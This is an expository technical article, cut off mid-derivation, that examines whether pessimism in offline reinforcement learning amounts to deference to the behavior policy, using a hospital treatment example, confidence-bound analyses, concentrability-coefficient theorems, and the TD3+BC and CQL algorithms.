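# Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning as Deference to the Behavior Policy

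## Offline reinforcement learning, the behavior policy and what deference means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions in sequence to collect as much reward as possible. Usually the learner acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot act and has to work out a good way of deciding from a fixed dataset of another decision-maker's past decisions and their outcomes. This matters where trial and error is dangerous or slow. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, where people are part of the environment and are hard to simulate accurately.

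The usual safeguard in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of any course of action with little data behind it. The data depend on what the earlier decision-maker chose to do, so pessimism ties the learner to that decision-maker to some degree. How close this tie is, and whether it counts as deference, remains an open question.

### A doctor's log

Suppose one doctor on a hospital ward treats a particular infection, and the hospital records every case. At each visit, the doctor looks at the patient's vital signs, test results and history, which make up the state, and chooses a treatment, which is the action. An analyst later converts the patient's recorded outcome into a numerical reward, say 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the state, and it can be random (for example, drug A nine times in ten and drug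 C otherwise). The value of a policy is the average total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting a little less. The value of an action is the expected total reward from giving that treatment now and following the policy afterwards.

The behavior policy is the rule that produced the data. When a person produced the data, as in this ward, that person is the demonstrator. The behavior policy need not be a single rule. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* allows for data from a mixture of policies, or from human experts who adapt as they go, and a ward with five doctors on rotation would produce similar data. No one has the rule written down, either. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, test their methods on medical data and point out that one cannot expect to know the functional form of a doctor's behavior.

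Statisticians call the doctor's probability of choosing a treatment, given the recorded history, the treatment propensity. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the behavior policy and the propensity are mathematically the same object, but that this does not justify a causal interpretation. A causal interpretation requires, among other things, that the recorded history contain whatever influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If she gives the strong drug to patients who look grey, and nobody records greyness, the drug will look worse than it is. Caution about small samples does not fix this, because the error remains even with a million patients.

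### Why picking the best average fails

Suppose the log holds 415 patients in the same state. Of the 400 patients given drug A, 280 recovered. All three patients given drug B recovered, as did ten of the twelve given drug C. The obvious procedure is to estimate each drug's average outcome and choose the highest, which here means choosing drug B based on three patients.

A sample of three is small, and choosing the option with the highest estimate adds to the problem because it favors overestimates. If ten drugs each cure exactly half of all patients and each is given to three people, any one drug has a one-in-eight chance of curing all three. The chance that at least one drug does so is about 74 percent, and choosing the drug with the best record would then select one that appears to cure everyone. *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls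 this maximization bias and warns that a naive offline algorithm can return a policy whose value it severely overestimates.

An online learner recovers from the mistake. It prescribes drug B, some patients fail to improve, and the average comes down. Overestimation can even help, since it leads the learner to try more treatments. Offline, nobody prescribes drug B during training, so there are no new outcomes and the estimate stays at 100 percent until the policy is used on real patients. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) warns that an over-optimistic policy might recommend treatments that look effective in limited data but are unproven or unsafe.

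The error compounds when treatment takes several steps. The value of a drug on day one includes the value of the state the patient reaches on day two, and standard methods calculate that value by assuming the patient then gets the treatment with the highest estimated value. An inflated estimate for a treatment nobody gave on day two therefore raises the estimate of every day-one treatment that leads to that state. A neural network also estimates values for treatments that never occur in the log, by extrapolating from those that do. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains treatment policies on simulated patients, gives this as its reason for using a conservative method.

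One could trust the naive procedure if the log covered every policy it might choose. Jiang and Xie show that when each sequence of decisions leads to a different state, the number of plans to cover grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, choosing among four treatments a day for ten days gives more than a million possible courses of treatment.

### Estimate minus penalty

Pessimism replaces the plain estimate of a policy's value with a deliberately low one, lower where the data are thinner. In the ward, the simplest version scores each drug by a lower confidence bound (LCB), which is its average outcome minus a penalty that shrinks as more patients receive it. For outcomes between 0 and 1, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) supplies a penalty:

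penalty = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of patients who received the drug, and δ is the accepted chance that the true recovery rate differs from the average by more than the penalty. The table below uses δ = 0.05 and omits a small correction for comparing several drugs at once. The last row is for a second ward, identical except that its doctors used drug C more often.

| Ward | Drug | Patients | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
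|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| First | B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| First | C | 12 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Second | C | 100 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.66 |

In the first ward the pessimistic rule picks drug A, the doctor's usual choice. In the second, the same rule picks drug C, which is not the usual choice there.

Jiang and Xie give a short argument for why this works. Write R for a drug's true recovery rate and R⁻ for its lower bound, and let â be the drug with the highest lower bound. If the bounds hold, R(â) is at least R⁻(â), which in turn is at least R⁻(a) for any other drug a. So

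R(a) − R(â) ≤ R(a) − R⁻(a).

The loss from choosing â instead of a is at most the amount by which the method underestimated a. Errors about the other drugs don't affect this bound. Since a can be any drug, the learner's choice is still at least nearly as good as a decent drug with plenty of data, even when the best drug has hardly any.

The doctor affects the penalty only through n. If she gives a drug with probability μ, then about Nμ patients in a log of N will have received it, so a drug she gives a quarter as often carries twice the penalty. Her influence on the learner is weaker than the word "copying" suggests in that it fades as the log grows, even if her habits never change. With ten times as many patients in the first ward, and the same proportions and recovery rates, drug C would score above drug A (0.71 against 0.68). Her influence is also stronger than "copying" suggests, because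 a drug she never gives has no data, however long the log. Her influence therefore fades only within the data support, the set of states and actions that the data distribution can produce.

Other methods penalize the learned policy directly for departing from the behavior policy. *Know Your Boundaries* (2022) describes offline RL as balancing high reward against closeness to the data. Jiang and Xie make the same point by contrast with online learning. Optimism drives an online learner out of the current data distribution, while pessimism keeps an offline learner inside it.

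### Cloning, and the range of datasets

The simplest way to stay inside the data is to imitate the policy that produced it. Behavior cloning does this with supervised learning, predicting the demonstrator's action in each state. In the first ward it would learn to give drug A about 96 percent of the time. Because it ignores rewards, it would learn the same thing if every recovery in the log were changed to a death. *Know Your Boundaries* calls it obvious that simple cloning cannot extract a good policy from data generated by suboptimal policies, and *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) adds that cloning does worse in states far from its training data.

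How much any of this matters depends on the dataset. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, arrange datasets along a line. At one end is expert data, which an excellent policy generated and on which cloning does well. At the other is uniform coverage, where the log contains every state and action, including treatments no competent doctor would choose. Ordinary value-maximizing methods suit that end and can diverge on narrower data such as human demonstrations. Most real datasets lie somewhere between, and the analyst usually does not know where. (The paper measures the position by a concentrability coefficient, which compares how often the best policy and the data visit the same situations.)

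A consistent doctor leaves a narrower log, with few comparisons to learn from. The medical benchmark avoids this problem by adding small random perturbations to the simulated treatments, which is hard to imagine on a real ward. A narrow log also isn't evidence of skill, because a mediocre doctor with fixed habits leaves one as narrow as an expert's. A pessimistic learner has the same reason to stay near either log.

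### The claim, and who makes it

On narrow data, a pessimistic learner tends to stay with the demonstrator because every alternative carries a heavy penalty. On broad data the penalties shrink, so the learner follows the rewards and can improve on the demonstrator. In mentor deference, an agent hands a decision to a trusted person or policy when it is unsure. The pessimistic learner also relies on someone else's judgment where evidence is limited, but it does so without consulting anyone when it acts. The claim under examination is that pessimism is therefore an implicit, offline form of deference.

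No author seems to have described pessimism as deference to the behavior policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues come closest. They prove that the LCB method matches the performance of behavior cloning on pure expert data and that, in one of their settings, it moves smoothly from imitation to ordinary offline learning as the data broaden. But their result concerns how much reward the learner loses, and two policies can lose the same amount while prescribing different drugs. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that its formulation unifies the separate literatures on staying close to the behavior policy and on pessimism. This gives the claim some support, but it is a statement about algorithms.

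Two sources give reasons to doubt that pessimism is deference. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) analyzes a pessimistic method that does not require the learned policy to stay close to the behavior policy, and proves that in one standard class of problems no method can do much better from the same data. If pessimism is near-optimal without any reference to the behavior policy, then ending up near that policy may be a by-product of following the evidence. Sharma and colleagues use the word "defer" only for a mechanism of their own because, they argue, existing regularization and safe-improvement methods do not effectively allow deferring. The claim that pessimism is deference is therefore an interpretation assembled from separate results, and it may hold for only some pessimistic methods.

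### Four tests of deference

Agreement with the behavior policy is weak evidence of deference to it. A second doctor who studies the same log and arrives at the same prescription has not deferred to anyone. Four questions are more useful for identifying deference.

Sharma and colleagues built a rule that clearly falls back on the doctor's choice where the agent's own knowledge is limited. For each state, it lists the treatments that appear in the log at least a set number of times and have an estimated value no lower than the doctor's average. If the list is empty, it outputs "DEFER" and the doctor decides. The LCB rule did something similar with drugs B and C in the first ward, but it behaves differently for a kind of patient the log does not contain. Every drug then has a count of zero, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the doctor's choice, even though a doctor in the room would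 still have an opinion.

Pessimism can also fall back on the behavior policy when the data are sufficient to do better. Sharma and colleagues construct an example with three opening moves: a safe, mediocre one that the behavior policy usually makes, one that leads to a large set of good states, and one that leads to a large set of bad states. Each good state appears rarely in the log, but together they appear often enough to show that the move leading to them is best. A method that penalizes uncertainty state by state fails to recognize this, and in their simulation it still did poorly with relatively large datasets.

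The LCB rule does not certify that the agent will do no worse than the behavior policy. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated confidence, that it improves on the status quo. In the second ward, the LCB rule switches to drug C, whose true recovery rate could be as low as 0.66, while drug A's could be as high as 0.77. A more guarded rule would maximize a low estimate of the gain over drug A. Drug A's gain over itself is exactly zero, so on these numbers the rule would keep drug A. This rule uses relative pessimism, whereas the LCB rule uses absolute pessimism. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that its relative version guarantees a policy no worse than the behavior policy at any strength of the penalty, while absolute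 pessimism gives improvement only at certain settings.

Some medical systems defer by handing live decisions to an expert. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) has the agent decide at every step whether to act or pass the patient to the expert, by estimating which would lead to the better long-term outcome. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) adds "defer" to the list of treatments. The reward for deferring is the reward for the doctor's own prescription plus a small bonus, and the size of the bonus controls how strongly training encourages the policy to defer. The mentor-consulting agent of Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter also learns from the answers it receives. The LCB rule can output only treatments. It has the doctor's past decisions about patients who happened to come in, but it cannot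 ask about the case where an answer would help most.

If the doctor watches the policy prescribe and tells the analyst that it is wrong, her objection doesn't change the policy until someone adds the case to the log and trains again. Even then, the case counts as one more patient with one more outcome, which barely changes a penalty based on hundreds of patients. The doctor can still overrule the policy by hand. She could also correct it before anyone uses it, if it changes current practice in few enough places for her to read through them. Sharma and colleagues designed their method to make only a small number of such changes so that a clinician can review each one.

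## What proofs show about expert data and broad data

The theorems of Rashidinejad and colleagues quantify how much a pessimistic learner depends on the doctor's choices. They bound the learner's loss, which is the value of the best policy minus that of the learned one, averaged over random draws of the logs. They cover three settings. A multi-armed bandit has one state and several actions, or "arms", as if every patient were alike. A contextual bandit has several kinds of patient, and each patient gets one treatment. In a Markov decision process, today's treatment also affects the patient's state tomorrow.

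### Distance from expert data

Write d\*(s, a) for the share of time that the best policy spends in state s taking action a, and μ(s, a) for the share of the log that shows the same pair. The single-policy concentrability coefficient C\* is the smallest number for which

d\*(s, a) ≤ C\* · μ(s, a) for every s and a.

When the doctor follows the best policy, the two sets of shares are the same and C\* is 1. Since each set of shares sums to 1, the best policy would also make at least 1/C\* of the decisions in the log, so if C\* is 2, at least half of them are good. With only one state, C\* is 1 divided by the best drug's share of the records. If the records are spread evenly over ten state-action pairs, C\* is at most 10.

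Unlike uniform coverage, C\* depends only on how well the log covers the best policy, so a log with no harmful treatments can still have a C\* of 1. An expert's narrow log has a C\* of 1, while an equally narrow log from a mediocre doctor with fixed habits has an infinite C\* if she never gives the best drug. Steier notes that when C\* is infinite, no method can be relied on to improve the policy without further assumptions.

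The analyst can't compute C\* without already knowing the best policy, so the goal is an algorithm that does as well as possible at every value of C\* without taking that value as input. Rashidinejad and colleagues call such an algorithm adaptive.

### One state

With k drugs and N records, the LCB rule scores each drug by

average − √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

and picks the highest score. This is the ward's penalty with a k inside the logarithm, to allow for comparing k drugs at once. A drug with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues set δ to 1/N, so the rule becomes slightly more cautious as the log grows.

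As before, the loss can't exceed the amount by which the rule underestimates the best drug, which is at most twice that drug's penalty when the confidence bounds hold. The best drug should have at least N/C\* records, and with high probability it has at least half that many. Substituting that number into the penalty gives

loss ≤ 2 √( C\* ln(2k/δ) / N ).

The loss therefore shrinks like √(C\*/N), and to halve it one needs four times as many records.

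Choosing the drug with the highest average has no such guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a log of N records in which the best drug accounts for more than 90 percent of the records and always gives the same reward. There are N³ drugs in all, and each of the others gives a 5 percent larger reward half the time and nothing otherwise. Nearly all of these other drugs that appear in the log appear exactly once, and about half of those gave the larger reward. One of them almost always has the highest average, so the loss from choosing by average stays the same as N grows, while the LCB rule's loss goes to zero.

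### A thousand patients and two drugs

In this example, two drugs have true recovery rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the log covers 1,000 patients, and δ = 1/1,000. The penalty is 2.04/√n. The table uses each drug's true rate as its average, except that a drug with a single patient gets the most favorable result, a recovery.

| Patients on better drug | Patients on worse drug | C\* | Better drug's score | Worse drug's score | LCB picks |
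|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | 1.001 | 0.836 | −1.036 | better |
| 1 | 999 | 1,000 | −1.036 | 0.436 | worse |
| 19 | 981 | 53 | 0.433 | 0.435 | worse |
| 20 | 980 | 50 | 0.445 | 0.435 | better |

In the first two rows, the LCB rule agrees with a learner that copies the doctor's usual choice, which is right in the first row and wrong in the second. Nothing in the rule distinguishes the two cases. The rule switches to the better drug once 20 patients have received it, so a doctor who chooses wrongly 98 percent of the time still supplies enough evidence to correct her. Because recoveries vary by chance, the switch at 20 patients is not certain. If the worse drug always yields exactly 0.5 and the better one yields 1 nine times in ten, the rule needs at least 18 recoveries among the 20 patients, which happens 68 percent of the time. With 30 patients it needs at least 25, which happens 93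 percent of the time.

The required number of patients grows only with the logarithm of N. In a dataset of a million patients, 47 on the better drug would be enough, or about one in 21,000. The theorem requires far more patients on the better drug than the rule typically needs. In this example, it guarantees the right choice only when the expected number on that drug is at least about 210 of the 1,000 patients.

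### The two limits of the penalty

The penalty is √(L/n), where L = ln(2k/δ)/2. Here L is about 4.1, and the analyst can raise it by choosing a smaller δ. As L approaches zero, the rule chooses the drug with the best average. Recovery averages can differ by at most 1, so once L is large enough that the penalties differ by more than 1, the rule chooses the drug with the most records regardless of outcomes.

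The published version of the theorems gives an idea of how quickly this happens. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a single rule for bandits and contextual bandits, with a constant of 2,000 where the rule above has one half. In the two-drug example, the learner then stays with the worse drug until the better one has 466 of the 1,000 patients, close to the 500 at which the better drug overtakes the worse one in number of records. A constant this large may be convenient for a proof, but it makes the learner nearly a copy of the doctor.

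Choosing the most common drug is the one-state version of cloning, and it can work very well when C\* is below 2. The best drug then has more than half the records on average, so the most common drug is wrong only when chance reverses the majority. For C\* = 1.5, the bound on the loss is about 0.003 with 100 patients and below 10⁻²⁵ with 1,000, where the LCB bound is 0.22. If C\* is above 2, the most common drug can be the wrong one, and more records don't help.

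One might hope that some value of L gives the best of both. The non-adaptivity theorem rules this out with two examples:

- At C\* = 1.5, the better drug has two thirds of the records and always yields 0.5. The other yields 1 slightly less than half the time and 0 otherwise. The LCB rule's loss is at least of the order of e^(−32L) divided by N. To match the exponentially small loss of the most common drug, L would have to grow like a power of N.
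- At C\* = 6, the better drug has one sixth of the records and yields 1 half the time. The other always yields slightly less than 0.5. The loss is now at least of the order of √(L/N), so an L that grows like a power of N makes the loss shrink more slowly than 1/√N.

If L = √N and the log has a million patients, √(L/N) is about 0.032, compared with 0.003 under the usual choice of δ = 1/N. To set the penalty, the analyst would need to know which kind of doctor produced the log, and the log doesn't contain that information.

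This result counts against the simple version of the deference claim. Copying the doctor means treating frequent use of a drug as evidence that the drug is good, whereas the LCB rule uses that frequency only as a sample size. On near-expert data with one state, the LCB rule falls short of the best possible rate because it relies too little on the doctor's judgment.

### When the demonstrator is usually wrong

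The guarantee above assumes something about the doctor, that C\* is finite and not too large. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They fix the number of records per arm and allow any rewards, so the best arm may be the one with the least data. They study every rule that scores an arm by its average plus α/√n, where n is the arm's number of records. The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, picks the arm with the best average when α is zero, and is optimistic when α is positive, favoring arms with few records.

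All of these rules are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no rule has a much smaller worst-case loss, provided that α isn't too large in either direction. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the worst-case loss depends on the arm with the fewest records, and scales roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of records for that arm. If one drug has a single patient, every rule has a bad worst case, so minimax optimality doesn't distinguish between them.

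The rules are easy to tell apart in the example with 999 patients and one patient, where a recovery counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0. The table gives the average loss.

| Rule | Better drug has 999 patients | Worse drug has 999 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (LCB) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Best average | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Optimistic | 0.40 | 0 |

If the doctor is as likely to favor the worse drug as the better one, choosing the drug with the best average has an expected loss of 0.12, while the pessimistic and optimistic rules each have an expected loss of 0.20. The pessimistic rule is best only if the doctor favors the better drug with probability above 0.64, and the optimistic rule is best if that probability is below about 0.17. Pessimism is therefore justified here only if there is reason outside the log to have some confidence in the doctor.

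With more arms, pessimism can be justified with less confidence in the demonstrator. Xiao and colleagues compare the pessimistic and optimistic rules when some arms have unlimited data and the rest have one record each. Pessimism does well if at least one well-tested arm is good. Optimism does well only if, for some good arm, every worse arm is well tested. If five of ten arms are chosen at random to get unlimited data, the pessimistic rule has the smaller upper bound in at least 251 of every 252 cases, compared with at least half when there are two arms. These results compare only upper bounds, but each rule also won in some simulations with 100 arms. Pessimism won when the behavior policy mostly played a good arm, and optimism won when the near-optimal arms had few records and the others had many.

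Xiao and colleagues prove that any algorithm that performs optimally in one environment must do arbitrarily worse than an optimal strategy in some other. Pessimism is still optimal under their weighted criterion, which measures a rule's loss relative to the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value from the log. That criterion is lenient exactly where the demonstrator rarely tried the best arm, so an analyst who cares most about correcting a bad demonstrator has little reason to adopt it.

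### Several kinds of patient

With S ≥ 2 kinds of patient and one treatment each, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the LCB rule's loss is at most of the order of

√( S(C\* − 1) / N ) + S/N,

ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case at any value of C\*. Here the LCB rule is adaptive.

The S/N term comes from rare kinds of patients. If one kind makes up a share p of patients, a log of N expert decisions misses it entirely with probability (1 − p)^N, and missing it loses at most p in expected reward. The product of the two is largest when p is about 1/N, where it is about 0.37/N, and summing over S kinds gives a loss of order S/N. A learner that copies an expert loses reward in the same way, because it fails only on kinds of patients missing from the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues credit the corresponding result for treatments over several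 steps to Nived Rajaraman and co-authors, who showed in 2020 that behavior cloning achieves the smallest possible loss on expert data, of order 1/N.

The square-root term comes from patients for whom the doctor's choices are mixed. If the best drug for some kind of patient appears at least ten times as often as all the others together, its penalty is less than a third of any rival's, and the LCB rule picks it almost surely, even if the difference in recovery rates is tiny. For the other, mixed kinds, the learner has to compare averages, which are off by roughly 1/√n. At most a share 1 − 1/C\* of the log can go to drugs other than the best one, so the mixed kinds make up at most 10(C\* − 1) of future patients. This bound is small when C\* is close to 1, and it gives the square-root term its factor of C\* − 1.

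With 100 kinds of patient, and with constants and logarithms left out, the formula gives these losses:

| C\* | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 | Improvement from 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 100-fold |
| 1.01 | 0.020 | 0.0011 | 18-fold |
| 1.1 | 0.042 | 0.0033 | 13-fold |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.0101 | 11-fold |

The rate changes from 1/N to 1/√N because the learner's task changes from remembering to estimating. The two terms are equal when C\* − 1 = S/N. For S = 100, this happens at C\* = 1.01 with 10,000 records and at C\* = 1.0001 with a million. The cloning-like rate therefore holds only when the data is almost purely expert, and the range of C\* where it holds shrinks as the log grows.

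The non-adaptivity problem disappears once there are at least two states, such as two kinds of patient. With one state, copying an expert has an exponentially small loss that the LCB rule can't match. With two or more, every method has a loss of at least order 1/N because some patients are rare, and the LCB rule achieves that rate.

Simple copying also loses its advantage. A log of 11,000 records might contain 9,100 common patients, who all got their best drug, and 1,900 rare patients, of whom 900 got their best drug and 1,000 got a worse one. If 91 percent of future patients are common and 9 percent are rare, the log has a C\* of 1.1. Yet the most common drug for rare patients is the worse one, and a learner that copies the most common drug will keep making that mistake however many records it sees. With the one-half constant, the LCB penalties for the two drugs differ by only 0.004, so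 the rule picks the better drug if its average is more than 0.004 higher. Copying fails in this way only if rare patients are over-represented in the log. If the log had the same mix of patients as the future, a C\* below 2 would guarantee that the best drug is the most common one for every kind of patient, apart from chance.

The proof also covers comparison with someone other than the best doctor. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the bound against any fixed, non-random rule, with C\* replaced by the same ratio computed for that rule. A mediocre doctor who always treats the same kind of patient in the same way has a ratio of 1 to her own log (if future patients resemble past ones). The learner's value therefore falls short of hers by at most about S/N. This is the closest the theorems come to deference to a demonstrator as such, since the bound holds whether or not she is any good. (Guarantees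 measured against a baseline policy have a literature of their own.)

### Matching losses and matching prescriptions

Proofs for expert data show only that pessimism and cloning have matching losses. The pessimistic rule as first written can still prescribe the opposite of what the doctor did.

In the March 2021 version of the paper, Rashidinejad and colleagues define the contextual-bandit rule with a penalty of 1 for an action that never appears in the log. An action that appears n times gets a penalty of √(2000 ln(2Sk/δ)/n). Suppose there are two kinds of patient, two drugs and 1,000 records, and that all 500 patients of one kind got drug A, with 90 percent recovering. The scores for this kind of patient are:

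- drug A, given 500 times: 0.9 − 6.0 = −5.1
- drug B, never given: 0 − 1 = −1
- drug B, had one patient received it and recovered: 1 − 134 = −133

The rule prescribes drug B, which the doctor never used, over drug A, which cured 450 people. If the log had contained a single successful trial of drug B, the rule would not have chosen it. The rule keeps choosing drug B until the log has about 6,400 patients of this kind. The theorem still holds, because at 1,000 records the bound with its constants included is far above 1 and excludes nothing. Once the log is large enough for the bound to be informative, the rule picks drug A for nearly all patients.

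In the published version, Rashidinejad and colleagues remove the problem by giving an action with no records the same penalty as an action with one. Drug B now scores −134, so the rule prescribes drug A. It would do so even if all 500 patients had died, because drug A would still score −6. Under this convention, if a doctor gives each kind of patient only one drug, the learner copies each of her actions wherever it has at least two records, so "collapse" is accurate. The word stops being accurate once she tries an alternative often enough, as with the 20 patients earlier.

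The single line that scores unseen actions therefore determines whether a pessimistic learner imitates the doctor or avoids her, and the published rates are the same either way. Anyone who describes an algorithm as deferring to its data should check that line first.

### Treatment in several steps

For Markov decision processes, Rashidinejad and colleagues combine the penalty with value iteration, a standard method that works out the value of each action from the values of the states it leads to. The update is

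score(s, a) = average reward − penalty + γ × estimated value of the next state,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. The algorithm gives each state the highest score among its actions and repeats. It uses a separate batch of the log at every repetition, which simplifies the proof, though the authors say that practice doesn't require it.

The algorithm also defaults to the most common action for each state in the first batch. It gives each state an initial value of zero and changes a state's action only when some score exceeds the state's current value. With a million records, two states, two drugs and γ = 0.9, each batch holds about 7,200 records. The penalty is then at least 24, while a reward is at most 1, so no score ever exceeds zero and the algorithm returns the doctor's most common choices unchanged. To displace one of them, a single batch would need more than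 four million records of the same state and drug. These constants are impractical, but the algorithm explicitly includes a fallback on the behavior policy, which the bandit rules don't have.

Its guarantees resemble those for contextual bandits when C\* is very close to 1 or well above it. Leaving out the dependence on γ, the loss is at most of order S/N when C\* is within roughly (log N)/N of 1, and at most of order √(SC\*/N) in general. The lower bound for any algorithm is of order √(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N. The upper and lower bounds match when C\* is very close to 1 or well above it, but not in between. With 100 states, a million records and C\* = 1.01, the upper bound is about 0.010 and the lower bound about 0.001. This gap matters because data from a competent doctor who is occasionally wrong falls in this range.

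Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm is optimal throughout and that the gap is a weakness of their analysis. The argument for contextual bandits does not carry over because each score now includes the estimated value of the next state. An action that appears ten times as often as its rivals has a smaller penalty, but errors in those later values can cancel this advantage. The researchers prove the conjecture for one small example with three decisions, two states at each step and two actions. In states where the better action gains less than about √((C\* − 1)/N), choosing the other loses little value. Where it gains more, the algorithm picks the better action with high probability.

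Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, settled how the number of records must grow with the length of treatment. Their algorithm estimates the ward's dynamics from the log and then plans with the estimates, using a penalty that adapts to how variable the outcomes are. For a loss of ε it needs on the order of SC\*/((1 − γ)³ε²) records. The exponent in the earlier guarantee was 5 instead of 3, so at γ = 0.99 the new bound is smaller by a factor of 10,000. The new guarantee also requires no minimum log size, whereas earlier methods with the best possible order achieved it only above some minimum. For one of them this minimum is of the order of H⁹SC\*, where H is the number of steps, which is about 200 billion records for ten steps, 100 states and a C\* of 2.

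Despite the paper's title, Li and colleagues' result doesn't prove the conjecture. Their guarantee bounds the loss by a quantity proportional to √(SC\*/N). On pure expert data this becomes √(S/N), which is worse than the S/N bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues had already proved. Li and colleagues show that their bound is the best possible for a family of problems defined by a cap on a modified coefficient, which is never larger than C\*. The same cap on C\* itself would define a smaller family, so a faster rate on near-expert logs remains possible.

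Jin, Yang and Wang's *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* came out shortly before these results and studies problems whose states can be described by d numerical features. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of dH, and that it doesn't examine how pessimism adapts to the composition of the data. The paper supports pessimism in general but gives no reason to expect a transition from imitation to improvement.

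*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent overview, describes the basic limits for problems with finitely many states and actions as settled only very recently, and in several major models but not all. Methods that estimate the dynamics first, like Li and colleagues', reach those limits even with very little data. It is still unknown whether methods that skip this step can do so in every case while keeping their lower memory use. Chen and colleagues also warn that sharp results exist only for relatively basic settings. Every penalty in this section depends on counting records, which isn't possible with real hospital patients because their measurements are continuous and they rarely repeat a state exactly. The deep-learning algorithms used in practice therefore need another way to be pessimistic.

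## What common algorithms become as pessimism is turned up

Deep offline algorithms replace the count of records with a penalty that a neural network can learn, and each has a setting that controls its pessimism. At the most pessimistic setting, the estimated rewards no longer affect the policy, and the algorithm reduces to its fallback. That fallback is behavior cloning for three widely used methods, but methods that penalize uncertainty have a different one.

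### TD3+BC

TD3 is an online algorithm that trains a critic, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action, and an actor, which learns to output the action the critic rates highest. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to fixed data by adding a cloning term. Their actor π maximizes the average over the log of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

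where a is the demonstrator's action. They set λ to α divided by the average size of Q, so that one α suits tasks with different reward scales, and they use α = 2.5. A smaller α means more caution. At α = 0 only the squared error is left, which *Expert or not?* (2025) gives as the simplest cloning objective. (*Improving TD3-BC* (2022) puts α on the cloning term instead, so there a larger α means more caution.)

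Suppose the action is a dose scaled to run from −1 to 1. For one kind of patient the doctor's doses average 0, and the critic estimates the value of dose a as 0.5 + 0.2a. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a recommended dose of 0.2α:

- α = 1 gives 0.2.
- α = 2.5 gives 0.5.
- α = 4 gives 0.8.

This answer doesn't depend on the number of patients or the spread of the doctor's doses. If she gave exactly 0 every time, the actor would still recommend 0.5, a dose whose value the critic can only estimate by extrapolating. If she tried every dose on thousands of patients and the data clearly showed that 1 was best, the actor would still recommend 0.5. The LCB penalty would rule out the untested dose in the first case and shrink for the well-tested dose in the second.

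In practice, performance is fairly insensitive to the exact value of α. Fujimoto and Gu found almost no difference between α = 2 and α = 3 on simulated robots, and worse results on some tasks at α = 1 and α = 4. Without the cloning term, the algorithm did well only on some datasets of random behavior.

Even in the cloning limit, the policy can differ from what the doctor did. Her average dose minimizes squared error, so if she gives half of these patients a dose of −1 and the other half a dose of 1, the clone gives everyone 0, which she never prescribed.

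A similar term appears in language model training. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) studies updates that learn from text another policy generated. These updates compare each text's reward with a baseline, usually the average reward for the same prompt. Lowering the baseline by a constant δ is the same as adding δ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the logged text, which is cloning. The paper proves that this shift acts as pessimism, and that with it the log needs to cover only a good policy instead of every policy the learner might consider. The paper's δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of prompts n grows, so the pull toward the behavior policy fades with more data, unlike the pull in TD3+BC with a fixed α.

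### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) places its caution in the critic. For discrete actions, the version that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call CQL(H) minimizes the average over the log of

α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ ( Q(s, a) − target )².

The sum runs over all actions a′, and the target is the observed reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. The squared term is ordinary value learning. The bracketed term lowers high estimates and raises the estimate for the logged action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the largest Q dominates the log-sum-exp, so the penalty mostly lowers the estimate for whichever action currently looks best.

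The bracket is also a cloning loss. Since Q(s, a) is the logarithm of exp Q(s, a),

log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) = −log [ exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′) ].

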